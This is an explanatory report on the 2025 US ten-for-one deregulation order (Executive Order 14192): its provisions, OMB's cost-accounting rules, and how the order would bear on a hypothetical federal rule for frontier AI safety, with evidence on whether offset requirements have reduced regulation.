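# The 2025 US ten-for-one deregulation order and a federal frontier AI safety rule

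## What does the 2025 deregulation order require?

On January 31, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14192, "Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation" (hereafter the 2025 order). An executive order is a president's written instruction to executive branch agencies. It cannot override a statute, and a later president can withdraw it. Under the 2025 order, an agency that wants to add a regulation must name at least ten existing ones for repeal and find enough savings among old regulations to cover the new one's cost.

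The order does not mention artificial intelligence, but it would apply to a federal regulation on the safety of frontier AI unless an exemption or a statute prevented it. "Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which a small number of companies build with very large amounts of computing power. A "frontier AI rule" here means a binding federal regulation that requires the developers of those models to report on, test, secure or delay them, or to submit them to audits. Supporters of such a rule argue that the companies now choose their own safeguards and can relax them under competitive pressure, while much of the harm from a failure would fall on outsiders. Federal policy has so far relied on voluntary measures, so any discussion of how the order would treat a frontier AI rule applies the order's text to a hypothetical case.

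### How an agency makes a rule

A federal agency can regulate only under authority that Congress gives it by statute. The statute covers a particular subject and leaves the agency to settle the details, often because the agency has technical expertise. A valid rule binds the public and the courts as a statute would, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (updated July 2026).

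The Administrative Procedure Act sets the default procedure for making a rule. The agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites its legal authority. Anyone may comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency reviews the comments, revises the proposal if it sees reason to, and publishes a final rule with its responses and a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. Under the good cause exception, an agency can skip notice and comment if they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. A court may strike the rule down, for example because the agency acted arbitrarily or exceeded its authority under the statute, and Congress may overturn it by joint resolution.

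An agency generally has to repeal a rule the same way it issues one, by proposing the change, taking comments and publishing a final decision. A requirement to repeal ten rules can therefore mean ten more rulemakings.

Agencies send their more important rules, called "significant" rules, to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OIRA reviews each rule before the agency publishes the proposal and again before it publishes the final version, and circulates the drafts to other agencies for objections. President Ronald Reagan set up this system in 1981. President Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force with amendments. OIRA ordinarily has 90 days for a review, according to a footnote in OMB's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*,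 with one possible extension.

Clinton's order, the White House's *Regulatory Planning and Review* (1993), treats a rule as significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, materially harm a sector of the economy, conflict with another agency's work, alter the budgetary impact of federal programs, or raise novel legal or policy issues. A frontier AI rule would probably qualify on the last ground even if it cost little. The order also contains the central test of American regulatory review, which requires an agency to assess a rule's costs and benefits, including those it cannot express in dollars, and to proceed only if it reasonably concludes that the benefits justify the costs. The agency should choose the alternative with the largest net benefits unless a statute directs otherwise. President Barack Obama's supplementary order in the Federal Register (2011) reaffirmed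 the test.

That test doesn't limit the total cost of an agency's rules. If a rule costs companies $1 billion and prevents $3 billion in damage, the agency may issue it, and then issue another like it the next month.

### From weighing benefits to capping costs

A regulatory budget caps the total cost that an agency's new rules may impose in a year, net of savings from repeals, much as an appropriation caps what the agency may spend. Dudley (2016), in *Can Fiscal Budget Concepts Improve Regulation*, lists the existing constraints on an individual American regulation as its enabling statute, the notice-and-comment procedure and the executive requirement of benefit-cost analysis. A budget adds a limit on the combined cost of new rules, so an agency at its ceiling has to choose among rules that would each pass the benefit-cost test, or offset the cost of a new rule by cutting the cost of old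 ones.

The idea of a regulatory budget began with support in both parties. According to the Cato Institute's *Constraining Regulatory Costs*, informal papers on it were circulating in the executive branch by late 1978. In 1979 Senator Lloyd Bentsen, a Texas Democrat, and Representative Clarence Brown, an Ohio Republican, introduced a bill, though *The Regulatory Budget Revisited* (Rosen and Callanan 2014) dates Bentsen's bill to 1978. Bentsen wanted an annual cap on the compliance costs that each agency could impose on the private sector, coordinated with the ordinary federal budget, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The eventual federal regulatory budget has bipartisan roots*. Congress's Joint Economic Committee recommended the measure in its first unanimous annual report in twenty years.

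In a 1980 report quoted by the legal blog Notice & Comment, President Jimmy Carter's economists described regulation as one of several claims on scarce resources. They suggested that "tools like the regulatory budget may have to be developed", but also noted difficulties with the idea. The Carter administration drafted legislation, and George H.W. Bush's administration later made its own proposals.

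Rosen and Callanan ask whether Congress or the president should impose a regulatory budget, whether it should be aggregate or incremental (roughly, whether it should cover all regulation or only additions to it), and whether it should count costs or net benefits. In both 2017 and 2025, Trump imposed the budget himself, applied it to changes in cost, and did not count benefits.

President Donald Trump's first version, Executive Order 13771, required two repeals for each new regulation and set a yearly ceiling on net costs (Federal Register, *Reducing Regulation and Controlling Regulatory Costs*, 2017). Broughel (2022), then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, calls it the first federal regulatory budget in US history. He also cites government texts on two earlier foreign rules, Britain's "one-in, two-out" and the one-for-one rule Canada put into statute in 2015. President Joe Biden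 revoked the 2017 order on the day he took office, on the grounds that agencies needed the flexibility to use "robust regulatory action" against the pandemic, climate change and other problems (White House, *Revocation of Certain Executive Orders Concerning Federal Regulation*, 2021).

### The order, section by section

*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025) repeats much of Trump's 2017 order word for word, and nearly all the changes make it stricter.

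| | 2017 order | 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Existing regulations to identify for repeal, per new regulation | At least 2 | At least 10 |
| Net cost of regulations finalized in the first fiscal year | "No greater than zero" | "Significantly less than zero" |
| Agency's yearly list of offsetting regulations | For each new regulation | In aggregate |
| Additions to and removals from the published agenda | No general approval requirement | OMB director must approve, unless the law requires otherwise |
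| Guidance, memoranda and interagency agreements | Not named in the definition of "regulation" | Named in the definition |

*Section 3(a), ten repeals.* Whenever an agency "publicly proposes for notice and comment or otherwise promulgates" a new regulation, it must identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal, unless the law prohibits this. At the proposal stage the agency only has to identify the ten, and the repeals come later. In March 2025, OIRA's acting administrator, Jeffrey Clark, told agencies that by the end of each fiscal year they should have finalized ten deregulatory actions for each regulatory one (Clark 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*). He also exempted steps that come before a formal proposal, such as an advance notice that asks the public for information. An agency could therefore publicly question AI developers about their testing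 practices before it had to identify any regulations for repeal.

Section 3(b) set a cost test for the first year. The net cost of all regulations that agencies finalized in fiscal year 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025, had to be "significantly less than zero", with repeals included. The OMB director was to decide what that meant. Clark set no common figure, but told agencies that the amount would depend on the burden of their existing rules and offered fiscal 2017 savings as a benchmark.

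Section 3(c) requires an agency, to the extent the law permits, to offset any new costs by eliminating existing costs "associated with at least 10 prior regulations". This clause links the ten repeals to the cost offset, which causes much of the confusion about the order.

Under Section 4(d), from fiscal 2026 on, the OMB director gives each agency a yearly cost allowance, which is the net cost its rules may add that year. The allowance may be negative, in which case the agency has to cut costs overall even if it issues no new rules. An agency may not issue a regulation that exceeds the allowance unless the law requires the regulation or the director approves it in writing. After the first year ended, OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025* said the 2026 allowances would come at a future date but gave no figures.

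Section 4(c) bars an agency from issuing a regulation that is missing from the latest published Unified Agenda, the government's list of rules in preparation, unless the law requires otherwise or the OMB director approves in writing beforehand. Section 4(b) gives the director control over adding rules to the list and removing them. The 2017 order also barred unlisted rules, but the White House now publishes the list less often. It skipped the edition due in the fall of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* (2026). The next edition came out on July 3, 2026, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) interprets it as the only one for the year, although a statute calls for two. If that pattern holds, an agency that decided in August to regulate frontier AI urgently would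 need the director's written approval or would have to wait most of a year.

Section 5 of the 2025 order defines a regulation much more broadly than Executive Order 12866, which defines it as a statement of general applicability that the agency intends to have the force of law. The 2025 definition covers any "agency statement of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements or interprets law or policy, including memoranda, administrative orders, guidance documents, policy statements and interagency agreements, whether or not the agency followed the Administrative Procedure Act. Read literally, it could cover a letter telling one AI company how an agency interprets the law.

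Clark's memorandum narrows this requirement considerably. Agencies must offset a final action only if it is significant, in roughly the sense of Executive Order 12866, and has costs above zero. They earn credit for any final action with costs below zero, significant or not. Section 5 of the order also excludes several kinds of regulation, including those on national security and any that the OMB director exempts.

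Section 6 puts the OMB director in charge and reinstates the 2003 edition of Circular A-4, OMB's manual for estimating costs and benefits. Section 8 gives no one a right to enforce the order in court, so only the White House can enforce it. Within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year, an agency that missed its targets must send OMB a plan for catching up.

The word "benefit" appears only once in the order, in the phrase "any right or benefit" in that closing disclaimer. Section 1 gives the order's aim as reducing "the private expenditures required to comply with Federal regulations". Clark nonetheless told agencies that Executive Order 12866 "remains the primary governing EO" on regulatory review and that they must still weigh benefits. An agency issuing a new rule must therefore show that the rule's benefits justify its costs, and then find offsets for those costs however large the benefits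 are.

### The count and the cost

The budget contains two requirements, which many descriptions of the order treat as one. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*, the official accounting for the first year, distinguishes them. Agencies must issue ten deregulatory actions for each new regulatory action, regardless of the actions' size, and they must stay within a cost allowance, regardless of how many actions they issue.

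As an invented example, suppose an agency with a cost allowance of zero for the year issued a testing rule for frontier models with a total cost of $100 million. Repealing ten obsolete reporting forms that together saved $2 million would meet the ten-repeal requirement but leave the agency $98 million short on cost. Repealing one rule that saved $500 million would cover the cost but leave the agency nine repeals short. Clark's memorandum makes the same distinction for withdrawn proposals. An agency that formally withdraws a significant proposal published before Trump took office can count the withdrawal as a repeal, but it gets no credit for savings because a proposal that never took effect imposed no costs.

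Press and law-firm summaries often give only one of the order's two requirements. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, told its clients that the order "mandates the elimination of ten regulations for each new regulation issued", which leaves out the cost test and blurs identifying a regulation for repeal with repealing it. The heading of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) blurs the same distinction, although the text beneath it gives both requirements. The Week's *The 7 biggest deregulation actions Trump has taken* overstates the cost test, reporting that new regulations should have no cost, a demand that the Economic Policy Institute, whose comment it quotes, considers "effectively impossible" to meet. The order in fact allows a new rule to cost a great deal if the agency saves enough elsewhere. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's short note, *Trump Administration Institutes "10-to-1"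 Deregulation Rule*, is more careful and states the two requirements separately.

A cheap reporting requirement for frontier AI and an expensive testing regime would each need ten deregulatory actions, so the count would be a heavier burden on the reporting requirement, relative to its size. Offsetting costs would be harder for the testing regime, because an agency with many small, outdated rules could easily find ten to repeal and still be unable to cover the cost of testing.

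## How are costs and savings counted under the order?

Section 3(d) of the 2025 order leaves the measurement of regulatory costs to the OMB director. OMB issued its method on March 26, 2025, in memorandum M-25-20, where Clark answered 43 questions about what agencies must count and how. OIRA's companion document, *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, contains the arithmetic.

### Which actions count

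Under the order, a significant final action that adds costs counts as a regulatory action, and any final action that cuts costs counts as a deregulatory one. Deregulatory actions include repealed rules, withdrawn guidance, shorter paperwork requirements and some agreements with foreign regulators that lower costs for Americans.

OIRA decides whether an action is significant, and a rule that looked minor as a proposal still needs offsets if OIRA finds the final version significant. Rules that the Biden administration proposed also need offsets if agencies finalized them after noon on January 20, 2025. Clark's memorandum also covers administrative orders that work like significant rules, such as federal public health orders.

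Congress and the courts can also change an agency's totals. If Congress overturns a final rule by joint resolution, the agency generally gets the credit. If a court strikes down a rule that predates the administration, OIRA decides case by case whether the agency gets credit. If a court strikes down a new rule, the agency gets no credit, but it can reuse that rule's offsets, minus what companies had already paid to comply.

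Because the two definitions differ, the official accounts can include savings but leave out new costs. Suppose an agency issues ten minor rules that each cost $5 million a year, and OIRA finds none of them significant. The agency also cancels a form that costs companies $1 million a year. Private costs rise by $49 million a year, but the accounts show one deregulatory action, no regulatory actions and a saving.

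OIRA defends the definitions by arguing that significant rules impose most of the quantifiable costs and that giving credit for small cuts encourages agencies to make them. In its first-year accounting, OIRA also says that Canada and Britain used related conventions. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) accuses OIRA of gaming its method to produce a higher ratio. OIRA's defense is stronger for the dollar totals than for the count of rules. If minor rules cost little, leaving them out barely changes net costs but greatly changes the ratio of repeals to new rules.

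*The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), counts 59 deregulatory and 28 regulatory rules among the significant rules that agencies published in the first half of 2026, a ratio of about two to one. CEI worked from the Federal Register and not from OIRA's list, so its totals may include rules that the order exempts. Even so, its ratio is far below the official 129 to one for fiscal 2025, which compares all deregulatory actions with significant regulatory ones.

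### From yearly costs to a single figure

One rule may require an expensive installation in its first year and little spending afterwards, while another costs the same every year. To compare them, agencies convert each rule's stream of costs or savings to a present value, the equivalent single sum today. Later amounts count for less because money in hand now can earn a return. At 7 percent a year, the rate Clark prescribed, a cost of $107 next year has a present value of $100.

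Agencies first restate their estimates in 2024 dollars using the GDP deflator, an economy-wide price index. They then add up the discounted amounts over what Clark called "the full duration of the expected effects". His memorandum does not specify a number of years. OIRA settles the point by presuming that every regulation and every repeal is permanent, unless the agency offers a specific and credible reason for a different period. For a cost C that recurs every year forever, the sum reduces to a division:

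present value = C/1.07 + C/1.07² + C/1.07³ + … = C ÷ 0.07

Multiplying a present value by 0.07 converts it back to a yearly amount, which economists call the annualized value.

OIRA illustrates the method with a new regulation that costs $200 million a year indefinitely and a one-year delay of a reporting requirement that saves $200 million once. The two cancel out in the first year, but the regulation's costs have a present value of $2.9 billion, while the delay's savings have a present value of $200 million. Expressed as a yearly amount, the delay saves only $14 million, which is what $200 million would earn each year at 7 percent interest. An agency that used the delay as an offset would still have to find savings of $186 million a year.

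The starting date also matters. OIRA converts every amount to its 2024 equivalent, so a cost that begins later is recorded as a smaller number:

recorded annual cost = C ÷ 1.07^(first year − 2024)

| First year of the cost | $200 million every year | $200 million once, as a yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $200 million | $14 million |
| 2025 | $187 million | $13 million |
| 2026 | $175 million | $12 million |
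| 2027 | $163 million | $11 million |

A regulation that costs $200 million a year from 2027 therefore takes up $163 million of an agency's annual budget, or about $2.3 billion in present value. Postponing a compliance date by a year cuts the recorded cost by about 6.5 percent, even if companies eventually pay the same amount every year. Early savings also count for more, so a repeal that saves $200 million a year from 2025 would cover a new rule that costs about $229 million a year from 2027.

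Circular A-4, the OMB manual, requires agencies to use both 3 and 7 percent when they weigh one rule's benefits against its costs, because the costs usually come first and a high rate shrinks the later benefits. OIRA uses only 7 percent for the budget under the order. It argues that the rate favors neither costs nor savings, because they come from different actions and either can come first. That is reasonable for timing, but the rate also affects how one-time amounts convert to permanent ones. At 3 percent, OIRA's $200 million delay would be worth $6 million a year instead of $14 million, so the 7 percent rate makes it easier to cover a lasting cost with a one-time saving.

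The presumption of permanence matters most for short-lived rules. A requirement that costs $200 million a year and expires after ten years has a present value of $1.4 billion, about half of what the standard formula gives. The agency would have to persuade OIRA to accept the shorter period. The presumption makes less difference for a rule that lasts decades, because only about 13 percent of a permanent cost's present value comes after year 30.

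The largest savings counted so far come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which in February 2026 withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare, along with the vehicle emission standards based on it. According to the Federal Register's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the EPA valued the savings under the order at $769 billion, or $54 billion a year. Its main modeling covered 2027 to 2055, and it assumed the final year's savings would continue indefinitely.

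Other methods give different totals for the repeal. In its ordinary analysis, the EPA estimated that vehicle technology would cost $730 billion less at a 7 percent discount rate and $1.09 trillion less at 3 percent. American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026), a think tank's running tally of federal rules, records $1.1 trillion, to stay consistent with its estimates for earlier rules. OIRA may also report in later-year equivalents, multiplying the 2024 figure by 1.07 for each year since. The EPA's $769 billion would then appear in a fiscal 2026 report as about $880 billion for the same repeal.

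### What the accounts leave out

Accounting under the order includes a rule's costs but not its benefits. The line between the two is partly conventional, because economists can describe a fall in hospital bills as either a benefit or a negative cost. Under Question 24 of Clark's memorandum, agencies must keep the categories they used in the past. An agency that has always listed the medical savings from its safety rules as benefits may not now subtract them from a rule's cost. Clark treats fuel savings from energy efficiency the same way.

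The convention also applies to repeals, so an agency that repeals a rule counts the costs it eliminates but not the benefits that are lost. Suppose a safety rule costs companies $100 million a year and prevents injuries worth $300 million a year, for a net public gain of $200 million a year. The agency would have to find offsets worth $100 million a year to issue the rule, and would earn a credit of $100 million a year for repealing it, even though the public would lose that gain.

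The EPA's repeal of its vehicle standards is an example of this convention. The standards raised the price of cars and trucks but cut what owners spent on fuel. In its ordinary analysis, the EPA counted the lost fuel savings against the repeal, using the savings over a vehicle's full lifetime in some scenarios and only the first two and a half years in others. The $769 billion recorded under the order is slightly more than the estimated saving on vehicle technology, which suggests that the EPA did not deduct the cost of the extra fuel. The order's accounting also excludes the additional greenhouse gas emissions that the EPA projected from 2027 through 2055, equivalent to 8,300 million metric tons of carbon dioxide. Liberal groups have criticized the administration's wider savings claims on similar grounds, according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

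Question 25 makes an exception for "enabling" rules, which let people produce or buy something that a regulation previously blocked. An agency can count the full value of the activity the rule makes possible as savings. Clark defines this value as consumer surplus plus producer surplus, minus fixed costs. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid minus what they do pay, and producer surplus is what sellers receive minus the least they would have accepted.

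If an agency legalized a type of delivery drone, for example, and each year buyers gained $60 million, sellers gained $50 million, and fixed costs were $10 million, the agency would record savings of $100 million a year. If it issued a rule that made existing drones safer, and buyers gained the same $60 million, it would not count that gain. The exception has a rationale, since a ban imposes a cost on people who would have used the product. It also means the accounts include what consumers gain from access to a product but not what they gain from protection against its risks.

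Payments that only move money from one group to another usually don't count either. A rule that sets a fee or fine, or changes a benefit program's payments, needs no offset unless it also distorts the market or imposes more than trivial requirements, such as new reporting. The government's own expenses do count, so if a rule makes an agency use more staff or equipment, the agency may have to offset that cost.

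Clark also limited what agencies can claim for repeals. When an agency repeals a recent rule, it generally can't claim more in savings than it originally projected in costs, unless credible new evidence shows that the first estimate was too low. It also can't claim money that companies have already spent. For example, if a rule requires equipment that costs $500 million upfront and $20 million a year to maintain, the agency needs about $786 million in savings to offset it, before any adjustment for starting dates. If the agency repeals the rule after companies have bought the equipment, it can claim only about $286 million in savings, the value of the maintenance they no longer need.

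### Two analyses of the same rule

Under Question 35 of Clark's memorandum, agencies must weigh benefits as Executive Order 12866 requires, for repeals as well as new rules, unless a statute prohibits it. A significant rule therefore goes through two calculations, and OIRA expects the results to differ.

| | Executive Order 12866 | The 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Question to answer | Do this rule's benefits justify its costs? | Do the agency's rules and repeals together stay within its cost allowance? |
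| Are benefits included? | Yes | No, apart from gains under enabling rules |
| Discount rate | 3 and 7 percent | 7 percent |
| Period | Varies from rule to rule | Permanent, unless the agency justifies another |

An agency can complete the benefit analysis without basing its decision on it. The EPA calculated the costs and benefits of withdrawing its vehicle standards but said it had not relied on any of that analysis to justify the repeal. It argued instead that it lacked the legal authority to keep the standards. The duty to weigh benefits is therefore weaker when an agency believes the law requires the result.

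Clark also tried to keep the budget out of the legal case for a repeal. An agency may not use its need for offsets as any part of the rationale for a deregulatory action, so it must justify each repeal on other grounds. Its notice of a new rule doesn't have to name the repeals that offset it, which makes it hard for outsiders to match new rules with specific repeals.

### Measured against what?

Any estimate of a rule's cost depends on the baseline, the state of the world without the rule. Circular A-4 governs the choice of baseline in general, and Question 29 adds instructions for cases where more than one baseline is plausible.

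Some rules, such as general permits under the Clean Water Act, update a program on a regular schedule. For the order's accounts, Clark told agencies to compare the new version with the old one, not with a world in which the permit lapsed and the activity became illegal. Otherwise an agency could claim enormous savings every few years just for renewing a permit, because renewal would count as saving a whole industry from closure. Clark applied the same logic to interim final rules, which take effect before the agency has considered public comments. When the agency later issues the final version, it records only how that version differs from the interim one.

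For a rule that carries out a new statute, an agency must use the world before Congress acted as the baseline. The agency's accounts therefore include the full cost of requirements that Congress imposed and left to the agency to implement, as well as the cost of the agency's own choices. In the separate analysis under Executive Order 12866, the agency may add a second baseline that isolates the effects of its own choices.

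An inflated baseline can create savings on paper. The GW Regulatory Studies Center questions part of the $47.7 billion in savings that the Department of Homeland Security recorded for fiscal 2025. The department rescinded security standards for chemical plants and the online portal that companies had used to comply with them, but Congress had let the legal authority for the standards expire in July 2023. The Center therefore finds it hard to see what continuing expense the rescissions removed. The savings would be real if Congress had been about to revive the program and the rescissions prevented this. Otherwise, the savings from these rescissions are close to zero. OIRA did not publish a cost worksheet for each action, so outsiders cannot check which baseline the department used.

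### Costs without a price

Question 30 tells agencies to make their best effort to put a dollar value on costs that are hard to estimate, sponsoring studies if necessary. When an agency proposes a rule, it must at least identify the costs it could not estimate, explain why, and ask the public for information that would allow an estimate in the final rule. OIRA then decides case by case how much weight to give any costs that still lack an estimate, depending on how large and how certain they seem.

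The memorandum therefore doesn't treat costs without a dollar estimate as zero, but a deregulatory action whose savings have no dollar estimate seems to count fully toward the ten-for-one requirement and add nothing to the cost allowance. OIRA's accounting for fiscal 2025 lists 22 deregulatory actions for the Department of the Interior and 26 for the Department of Labor, with savings of zero for both. Each of those actions lowered costs by definition, so either the savings were too small to show in a table in millions of dollars or the departments did not quantify them.

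### Saving, sharing and combining credits

An agency that does more than the order requires can bank the surplus deregulatory actions and dollar savings, and neither expires. In Clark's example, an agency that issues twenty deregulatory actions can apply them to two regulatory actions, now or in a future year. Similarly, an agency that saves $200 million and spends $150 million of it on a new rule can keep the other $50 million for later.

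An agency can have surplus savings and still lack enough deregulatory actions to offset a new rule. In fiscal 2025 the Federal Communications Commission finalized ten deregulatory actions and one regulatory action, and recorded net savings of $418 million. Unless it had other credits, the one regulatory action used up all ten deregulatory actions, and the agency would need ten more before it could balance another significant rule, even one that cost very little.

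An agency can use credits from anywhere within it, and a cabinet department counts as one agency, so a Commerce Department bureau could use savings from any other bureau in the department. An agency that can't find enough offsets may ask the OMB director in writing to approve a transfer from another agency, and OMB consults the agency that would supply the credits. The requesting agency must do this before it submits its rule for OIRA's review. Clark gave no criteria for when a transfer is appropriate and no procedure for compensating the agency that gives up its credits, so other agencies have little reason to volunteer.

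An agency can also reduce its need for offsets by combining changes in one rule. Suppose a rule exempts small firms from a requirement, which saves them $30 million a year, but makes them file proof of eligibility, which costs $5 million. If the agency issues both changes together, they are one deregulatory action that saves $25 million. The filing requirement could count as a regulatory action and need ten repeals if the agency issued it separately. Question 39 permits the combination if the provisions logically belong together, though OIRA may count them separately.

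Question 40 covers attempts to exploit these rules. An agency might split one repeal into ten to collect ten credits, or combine three unrelated new requirements in one rule so that it needs ten repeals instead of thirty. Clark told agencies to avoid both, saying that artificial divisions make rules harder to read and comment on. OIRA can withhold credit for the split repeal or count the combined rule as more than one. Because OIRA decides what counts as a logical unit, how the ten-to-one ratio applies depends heavily on its judgment.

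### When an agency misses its target

When the fiscal year ends, credits an agency carried over count toward both of its targets, and rules OIRA has exempted do not count against the agency. OIRA then publishes the results, including a list of actions and each agency's costs and savings.

An agency that misses its target must send OMB a catch-up plan explaining how far it fell short and why, and how and when it will comply. The deadline for fiscal 2026 is October 30, 2026. Under Question 43, OMB may recommend further steps, such as a public request for ideas about what to repeal, and may ask the agency to post its plan online. Clark's memorandum lists no fines and does not invalidate a rule because its agency missed the target. OMB has more power before a rule is issued, when OIRA is reviewing it and the OMB director can refuse to approve a cost above the agency's allowance.

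## Have offset requirements reduced regulation in practice?

Agencies reported more repeals than they needed in every year of the two-for-one order that Trump signed in January 2017, and again in the first year of its ten-for-one successor. They also issued fewer new rules when each order began. It is much harder to show that the orders caused this drop, because both came from a president who had promised to regulate less and chose the people running the agencies.

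### The two-for-one order, 2017 to 2020

OIRA's annual accounts for the 2017 order set all cost-cutting actions against significant new rules only, as the current ones do.

| Fiscal year | Deregulatory actions | Regulatory actions | Ratio | Reported savings, present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 67 | 3 | 22 to 1 | $8.1 billion |
| 2018 | 176 | 14 | 12.6 to 1 | $23 billion |
| 2019 | 150 | 35 | 4.3 to 1 | $13.5 billion |
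| 2020 | 145 | 45 | 3.2 to 1 | $144 billion |
| Total | 538 | 97 | 5.5 to 1 | Roughly $190 billion |

*The Economic Benefits of Current Deregulatory Policies* (2025), a paper by the White House Council of Economic Advisers that presents the first-term regulatory budget as a success, gives the same overall ratio. The ratio is lower when only significant actions are counted on both sides. In fiscal 2018 agencies issued 57 significant deregulatory actions, about four for each significant regulatory one. In fiscal 2019 they issued 61, or 1.7 for each, which is below the two-for-one ratio that gave the first-term order its nickname. About three-quarters of the four-year savings came in fiscal 2020, mostly from one rule that relaxed fuel-economy and emission standards for cars.

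The government as a whole was never close to running short of repeals. Ninety-seven regulatory actions needed 194 repeals, and agencies had 538. The number of new regulatory actions also rose every year, from 3 to 45, while the two-for-one requirement stayed the same. If a shortage of repeals had been holding rules back, agencies would have used most of the ones they had, at least in the later years. The order may still have worked earlier in the process, by discouraging officials from starting rules or by pushing them to look for repeals they would otherwise have ignored. We can't tell from the official counts how often either happened.

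Independent figures suggest a modest effect. American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) counts the entries in each spring edition of the government's list of planned rules. Under the two-for-one order, the number of significant rules on the list grew from 728 in 2017 to 1,192 in 2020. Biden revoked the order in January 2021, and the number barely changed that spring, reaching 1,207. The count includes repeals as well as new requirements, so it isn't a clear measure of how much agencies were regulating. The number of "major" entries, roughly those with the largest economic effects, rose under Biden from 195 in 2020 to 280 in 2023, but a change in agencies' priorities could explain that as well as the end of the regulatory budget could. American Action Forum also finds that 2018 was the only calendar year of Trump's first term in which agencies reported an overall reduction in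 regulatory costs. The official accounts report savings in all four fiscal years, partly because they leave out exempt and minor rules.

*The Deregulation Deception* (2021), by Cary Coglianese, Natasha Sarin and Stuart Shapiro, analyzed four years of federal regulatory data and concluded that the first Trump administration had accomplished much less deregulation than it claimed. It also found that economic trends before the pandemic had mostly begun years earlier. The Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of rules in force, grew from about 185,000 pages in 2016 to about 186,000 in 2019. *Trump Regulatory Policy* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2025), a lawyer's catalog of the second term's policy documents, describes the first term as having "more smoke than fire".

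None of these sources isolates the order from everything else that changed in 2017. On his first day in office, ten days before he signed the order, Trump had his chief of staff freeze rules still in preparation. His appointees then reversed their predecessors' priorities, as new appointees usually do. To measure the order's own effect, a researcher would need to know what the same appointees would have done without it, and no comparable group of agencies worked under the same president free of the order's influence. (The 2017 order did not bind independent commissions, but they differ from cabinet departments in too many other ways to serve as a clean comparison.)

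### Public Citizen v. Trump

The same problem of proof defeated the main legal challenge to the 2017 order. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council and the labor union Communications Workers of America sued in federal court in Washington nine days after Trump signed the order. They argued that it required agencies to base decisions on a factor Congress had not authorized. A statute directing a department to protect drivers or workers, for example, doesn't direct it to hold back a worthwhile rule because it has failed to find savings in unrelated ones.

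The court first had to decide whether the groups had standing, the right to bring the case. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. An organization can rely on an injury to one of its members. To do so, the groups had to identify a member whom a particular rule would have protected and show that the order had blocked or delayed that rule.

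Judge Randolph Moss dismissed the first complaint in February 2018 because the groups had not plausibly connected the order to an injury of that kind. They amended it, and a year later he let the case continue but declined to find that they had proved standing. Their best-developed example was a January 2017 Transportation Department proposal to make new cars exchange their speed and position by radio and warn drivers of impending collisions. A member planning to buy a car would be less safe if the rule were delayed.

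To win on that example, the groups needed evidence that the department would have moved faster without the order. The department had other reasons to hesitate, including a dispute over which radio technology cars should use. In December 2019, after the parties had gathered evidence, Moss ruled for the government on standing and never decided whether the order was lawful.

The court found too little proof that the order had an effect, which is a weaker conclusion than finding that it had none. An agency can shelve a draft rule without publishing its reasons, and the government can usually keep the internal discussions confidential. Suing over a rule that officials never drafted is even harder, because a plaintiff cannot say what it would have required or whom it would have helped. A group that blamed the 2025 order for the absence of a frontier AI rule would have to point to a specific proposal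 and rule out other explanations for its delay.

### The first year of ten-for-one

The official accounts for fiscal 2025 cover the period from Trump's inauguration to the end of September. OIRA reported 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones, and put the net savings at $211.8 billion in present value. Under the ten-for-one order, agencies needed only 50 repeals to offset the five regulatory actions.

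Of the 646 deregulatory actions, 218 changed the Code of Federal Regulations. The GW Regulatory Studies Center identifies the other 428 as guidance documents, policy letters and internal agency materials. It accepts that guidance can burden businesses, but points out that new administrations quickly withdraw their predecessors' guidance whenever the White House changes parties, so many of the counted actions would probably have occurred without the order. It also argues that most of the 218 changes to the Code removed text that no longer had any effect. The Department of Agriculture, for instance, took credit for deleting rules for tobacco programs that Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier.

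The Department of Health and Human Services issued two of the five regulatory actions, and the Environmental Protection Agency, the Federal Communications Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued one each. They are shaded in the action-by-action list, OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Report*. One of the health department's two is very probably the annual rule on hospital payments under Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. CEI lists the fiscal 2026 rule as regulatory, and the department had to finish it before that fiscal year began. The other fourteen cabinet departments, including Commerce, recorded no regulatory actions.

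Most of the reported savings came from three actions. In a December release, the White House (2025) attributed $128.6 billion to a Treasury rule on reporting the owners of companies, $25.4 billion to letting airline passengers keep their shoes on at security checks, and $20.3 billion to the withdrawal of a rule on laboratory tests. The three make up 82 percent of the government-wide total, leaving about $37 billion, net of new costs, for the other 643 deregulatory actions.

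The GW Regulatory Studies Center explains the largest item differently. It says that none of the Treasury's 118 actions were rulemakings and that most were notices in which the Internal Revenue Service, the tax agency, declared old guidance obsolete. It reasonably asks how withdrawing guidance on tax provisions that Congress had already repealed could save $128.6 billion. But the White House's figure for the ownership rule equals the Treasury's entire recorded saving, so the tax notices seem to have added almost nothing to the dollar total. If so, the Center's objection applies to the count of actions, where the notices helped raise the ratio to 129 to one, and the savings depend on a single rule.

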